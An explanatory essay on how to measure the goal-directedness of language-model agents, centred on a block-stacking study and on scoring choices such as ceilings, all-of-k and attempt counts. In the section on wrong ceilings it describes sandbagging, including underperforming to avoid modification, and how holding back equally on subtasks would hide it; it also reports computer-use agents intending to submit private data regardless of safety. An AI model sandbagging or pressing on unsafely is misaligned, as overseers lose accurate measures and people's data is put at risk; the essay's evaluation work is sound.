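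Subtracting the baseline matters a lot because even random choices produce fairly tall towers. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair is 17.5 cm, so an agent that chose at random would reach 86% of the best possible height, but its goal-directedness would be zero. If a model's real towers average 16.9 cm and its simulated ones 17.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.9 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.86.

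The other three tasks require more abilities. In one, the model knows the block heights and has to divide the blocks between two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. The ceiling depends on how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it adds heights, and how well it picks the best arrangement from a list. In another, the model also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last combines all of this with noisy measurement.

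### What the study found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four or five blocks and 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall could have been due to chance. A forum post about the study, *GDM paper*, puts both models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and argues that the test is already too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed.

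A model could fall short on the task and still score high on goal-directedness. No model built the two towers perfectly when the environment interfered, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness on that task because they built about as well as their separate results predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

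A longer task also puts more text in the model's input, which could worsen its performance even if it tries equally hard. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did worse. Long inputs therefore don't fully explain the shortfall.

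Another possibility is that the models didn't know how to combine the steps, which would be a lack of planning ability. Everitt and colleagues report that the models nearly always had the right general idea, though all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement of the towers might not be the best. Ignorance of the method doesn't easily explain the transcript in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take several measurements and then didn't.

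They also tried changing effort directly. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, mostly when there were five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed well below its ceiling. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models across a wide range of written tasks. Prompts that described a task as meaningless or futile lowered the quality and length of every model's answers, while encouragement, threats and promised rewards helped only some models.

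That study is related work rather than a replication, and it used models of the same generation or older. There doesn't seem to be a published replication of the block experiments on newer models. The eight original models all date from 2024 or early 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often invented the environment's responses. Most leading models now reason this way, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

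### Missing settings and missing runs

Everitt and colleagues don't list a sampling temperature among their experimental settings. If they used the same temperature throughout, part of its effect should cancel, because a temperature that makes a model measure badly lowers both the height of the towers it builds and the ceiling estimated from its subtasks. But the full tasks take more steps than the subtasks, so there are more chances for an unlucky sample to make the model stop measuring early. A model could then score lower at a high temperature even if its ability at each subtask had hardly changed.

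They also excluded runs that a model hadn't finished within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the others. Excluding these runs matters for measuring goal-directedness because wandering off is one way to stop pursuing a goal. Suppose a model builds the best possible tower in 24 runs and wanders off in the other six. It scores 1 if the tester drops those six runs, and 0.8 if the tester counts each as no better than a random tower.

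Counting an unfinished run as a tower of zero height would be far too harsh. With five blocks, a single such run in 30 would reduce an otherwise perfect model's score from 1 to 0.77, because the gap between a random tower and the best one is only 2.5 cm. It is better to report the number of unfinished runs and the score both with those runs excluded and with them counted at the baseline.

### The three scores measured against a ceiling

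R, R₀ and R_c are all expected values, so this measure of goal-directedness is based on averages. A tester could use best-of-k or all-of-k scores instead, as long as they calculate the agent's score and its ceiling the same way. For tower heights, the tester would first need to set a pass mark. Suppose an agent passes 72% of runs, would pass 80% if it fully used its abilities, and would pass none by acting at random.

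| Score | Actual | At the ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 0.998 | 0.9997 | 0.999 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| All-of-5 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Best-of-5 almost completely hides the shortfall. An agent that wastes one run usually passes in another, as it would at full effort, so both scores are close to 1. Even at a success rate of 0.40, half of what it could achieve, the agent's best-of-5 ratio would be 0.92. The effect is weaker on tasks that the agent rarely passes. With a success rate of 0.072 and a ceiling of 0.08, the best-of-5 ratio is 0.91, close to the ratio of the averages, 0.90.

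All-of-k magnifies the shortfall, because its ratio is the average ratio raised to the power k when the baseline is zero. A ratio of 0.90 becomes 0.59 for k = 5 and 0.12 for k = 20. If an agent scores 0.19 on all-of-5 but would score only 0.33 at full effort, most of its distance from a perfect score comes from limited ability. Without that ceiling for comparison, the 0.19 might look like proof that the agent keeps abandoning its goal.

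Requiring success in all 5 runs also magnifies estimation errors. If the rates of 0.72 and 0.80 each came from 30 pass/fail runs, the 95% interval for their ratio would be about 0.65 to 1.2, while the interval for the all-of-5 ratio would extend from about 0.1 to above 2. Graded results such as tower heights usually give more precise estimates, which is a practical reason to use them.

Even a precise ratio of 0.90 doesn't show how the agent falls short. It may put slightly too little effort into every run, or it may give full effort in 90% of runs and none in the rest. In the second case, the all-of-5 ratio of 0.59 is the chance that the agent pursues the goal in all five runs. A tester has to look at what happens within the runs to find out which case applies.

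### When the ceiling is wrong

The method assumes that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one, so that a model shows its full ability when it only has to measure a block. If the model also slacks on the small task, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. Suppose an agent could pass 80% of runs but deliberately holds back on both the subtasks and the full task. If its subtask results predict a 40% pass rate and it passes 40%, its measured goal-directedness is 1. *GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. But sandbagging lowers the score only if the agent holds back more on the full task than on its parts. Arghal and colleagues note that a system might deliberately underperform to avoid modification.

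The method also fails when an agent has hardly any relevant ability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a stone in a maze that contains cheese. A measure that compares behaviour only with the best possible behaviour works poorly here, because everything the stone could do is equally good. The paper grants that accounting for abilities could help with such cases. But the stone's return, its ceiling and the random baseline are all the same, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. An agent slightly more able than the stone has a defined but unstable score. If the baseline is 3% and the ceiling is 5%, an increase in the success rate from 4% to 5% raises the goal-directedness score from 0.5 to 1.

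For many tasks, a tester can't calculate a ceiling. Doing so requires dividing the task into parts and working out how well an agent with given abilities at each part would do on the whole. This is possible for stacking blocks, but it's hard to see how anyone would do it for repairing a software library, where finding the fault, understanding it and writing the repair depend on one another.

### Scoring attempts instead of successes

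A tester can avoid the ceiling by recording whether the agent tried. Everitt and colleagues did this with a task in which a model had to stack 15 blocks and the tower fell at a height they had chosen in advance. The model was told that strong winds had knocked the tower down and were making construction very difficult, and it could stop or start again. In one run, a version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that tended to rebuild were also the ones that scored high on goal-directedness in the main tasks.

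Counting attempts can distinguish agents that have the same success rate. For example, if agent C tries in 90% of runs and succeeds in 80% of those, its overall success rate is 72%, the same as that of agent D, which tries in every run and succeeds in 72%.

| Score | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average successes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| All-of-5, successes | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| All-of-5, attempts | 0.59 | 1 |

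When applied to attempts, all-of-k is the chance that the agent never drops the goal in k runs. This is much closer to what people mean when they demand pursuit on every run, because it doesn't penalise an agent for failing a task it is unable to do. The score still depends on k, as it does for successes.

Success rates can also mislead when an agent shouldn't pursue the goal. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer, and scored whether they intended to press on regardless of safety or feasibility separately from whether they succeeded. For example, an agent might decide to submit someone's private data but be unable to fill in the form. On average, the models showed such intentions in 80.8% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, would have looked the safest by completions alone, because they completed only 21.1% and 17.7% of the tasks. The researchers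 attribute these low rates to weak abilities, not restraint.

Attempts can be scored in more detail than pass or fail. The share of optimal moves, which Arghal and colleagues used, gives partial credit for steps towards the goal. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival analysis, which tracks when in a run the agent fails. For the 20-step agent at a temperature of 1, a survival curve would show 83% of runs still going after ten steps and 70% after 20. Survival analysis also handles runs that reach the step limit better, because it treats them as censored, counting them as having lasted at least that long instead of discarding them.

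The tester still has to decide what counts as trying. Stopping after a tower falls may be a sensible response to a report of strong winds, particularly when the environment has just offered to let the agent stop. Similarly, a model that takes fewer measurements while building a tower may not be trying less hard, because finding the tallest pair requires less information about the short blocks. In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two tallest four times each and the others once, an average of only 2.5 measurements per block, and built the best possible tower. It isn't clear that more measurements would have been better. The main score avoids this problem because it depends on the tower rather than the number of measurements.

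### Persistence that doesn't serve the goal

Some agents keep acting without pursuing anything. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes "action loops", in which an agent repeats a few actions without getting closer to completing the task. Everitt and colleagues reported the median number of measurements instead of the mean because of such loops.

Newer models still have the problem. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 13 of them the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit feedback that they didn't work. These runs would look very determined if scored by the number of actions or the time before the agent gives up. In 38 runs, some of them among those 13, the agent settled too early on a poor strategy without testing others. It may not have tried hard enough, or it may have been unable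 to think of anything better to test.

An agent can also persist and respond to feedback, yet make its work worse. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents with shorter and longer training horizons on command-line tasks. On one task, the agent with an 8K horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while the one with a 16K horizon succeeded in three of eight and took 23. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success. In transcripts from another task, however, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and broke the script while trying to correct it.

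One way to tell useful persistence from a loop is to change the situation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. An agent measuring a block to learn its height should stop sooner if the readings become exact, but an agent in a loop probably won't. Counting only steps that bring the goal nearer would also exclude loops, but the score would then partly depend on ability, since a weak agent may try hard and choose useless steps.

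### Reading intent from a transcript

When there is nothing suitable to count, someone has to read the transcript and judge whether the agent was trying. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes four kinds of failure that help with this judgment. An agent may form the wrong goal, misunderstand its surroundings, lose a correctly understood goal when distracted by an obstacle, or fail to check its work. Losing the goal is plainly a lapse in pursuit, misunderstanding the surroundings looks more like a lack of ability, and failing to check could be either.

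A real transcript doesn't always show whether a model stopped pursuing its goal or lacked the ability to reach it. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a model correctly planned to leave block a on its own and put b and c together. After the environment made it pick up the wrong block, it recovered, but then stacked a on c. It later wrote that its task was complete, but its lower tower was 5.1 cm tall instead of 8.9 cm. The model may have lost sight of its goal or lost track of the blocks, and a single run isn't enough to tell which. If it also built the wrong towers when simply told which ones to build, that would be good evidence of a lack of ability.

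Experiments that change one thing can also help show why a run failed. *OptionWorld* (2026) tested agents as personal assistants that had to follow unresolved matters over several days, such as an insurer's claim that a premium was unpaid when the bank had issued a receipt. In nearly half of the failures, the agent had obtained the main facts in time. Failing to follow up or try again was among the most common problems. Supplying missing facts led to success on some tasks, which suggests that those agents would have acted if they had known more. Reminders sometimes restarted an action, but the agent didn't always finish the remaining work in time, so forgetting was only part of the problem.

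Testers with thousands of transcripts often use a language model to judge them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) sensibly measures how far annotators agree on the categories of failure and calibrates the model before it labels the rest. But annotators can agree and still be wrong about intent, especially if they all rely on what the agent wrote. After its tower fell, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was determined to complete the task, and then completed it. A judge that gave more weight to words than to actions might give credit to an agent that wrote the same sentence and then stopped.

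A judge may also confuse effort with quality. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, a language model rated each answer for "effort and engagement" as well as quality, completeness and creativity. The motivation that models reported before and after a task correlated with judged effort at 0.31 to 0.44, and with overall performance at 0.33 to 0.41. These figures may be similar because motivated models both try harder and do better, or because the judge inferred effort from good answers. In the second case, the effort rating has the same weakness as a success rate, because an agent that did its best but produced poor work would get a low score.
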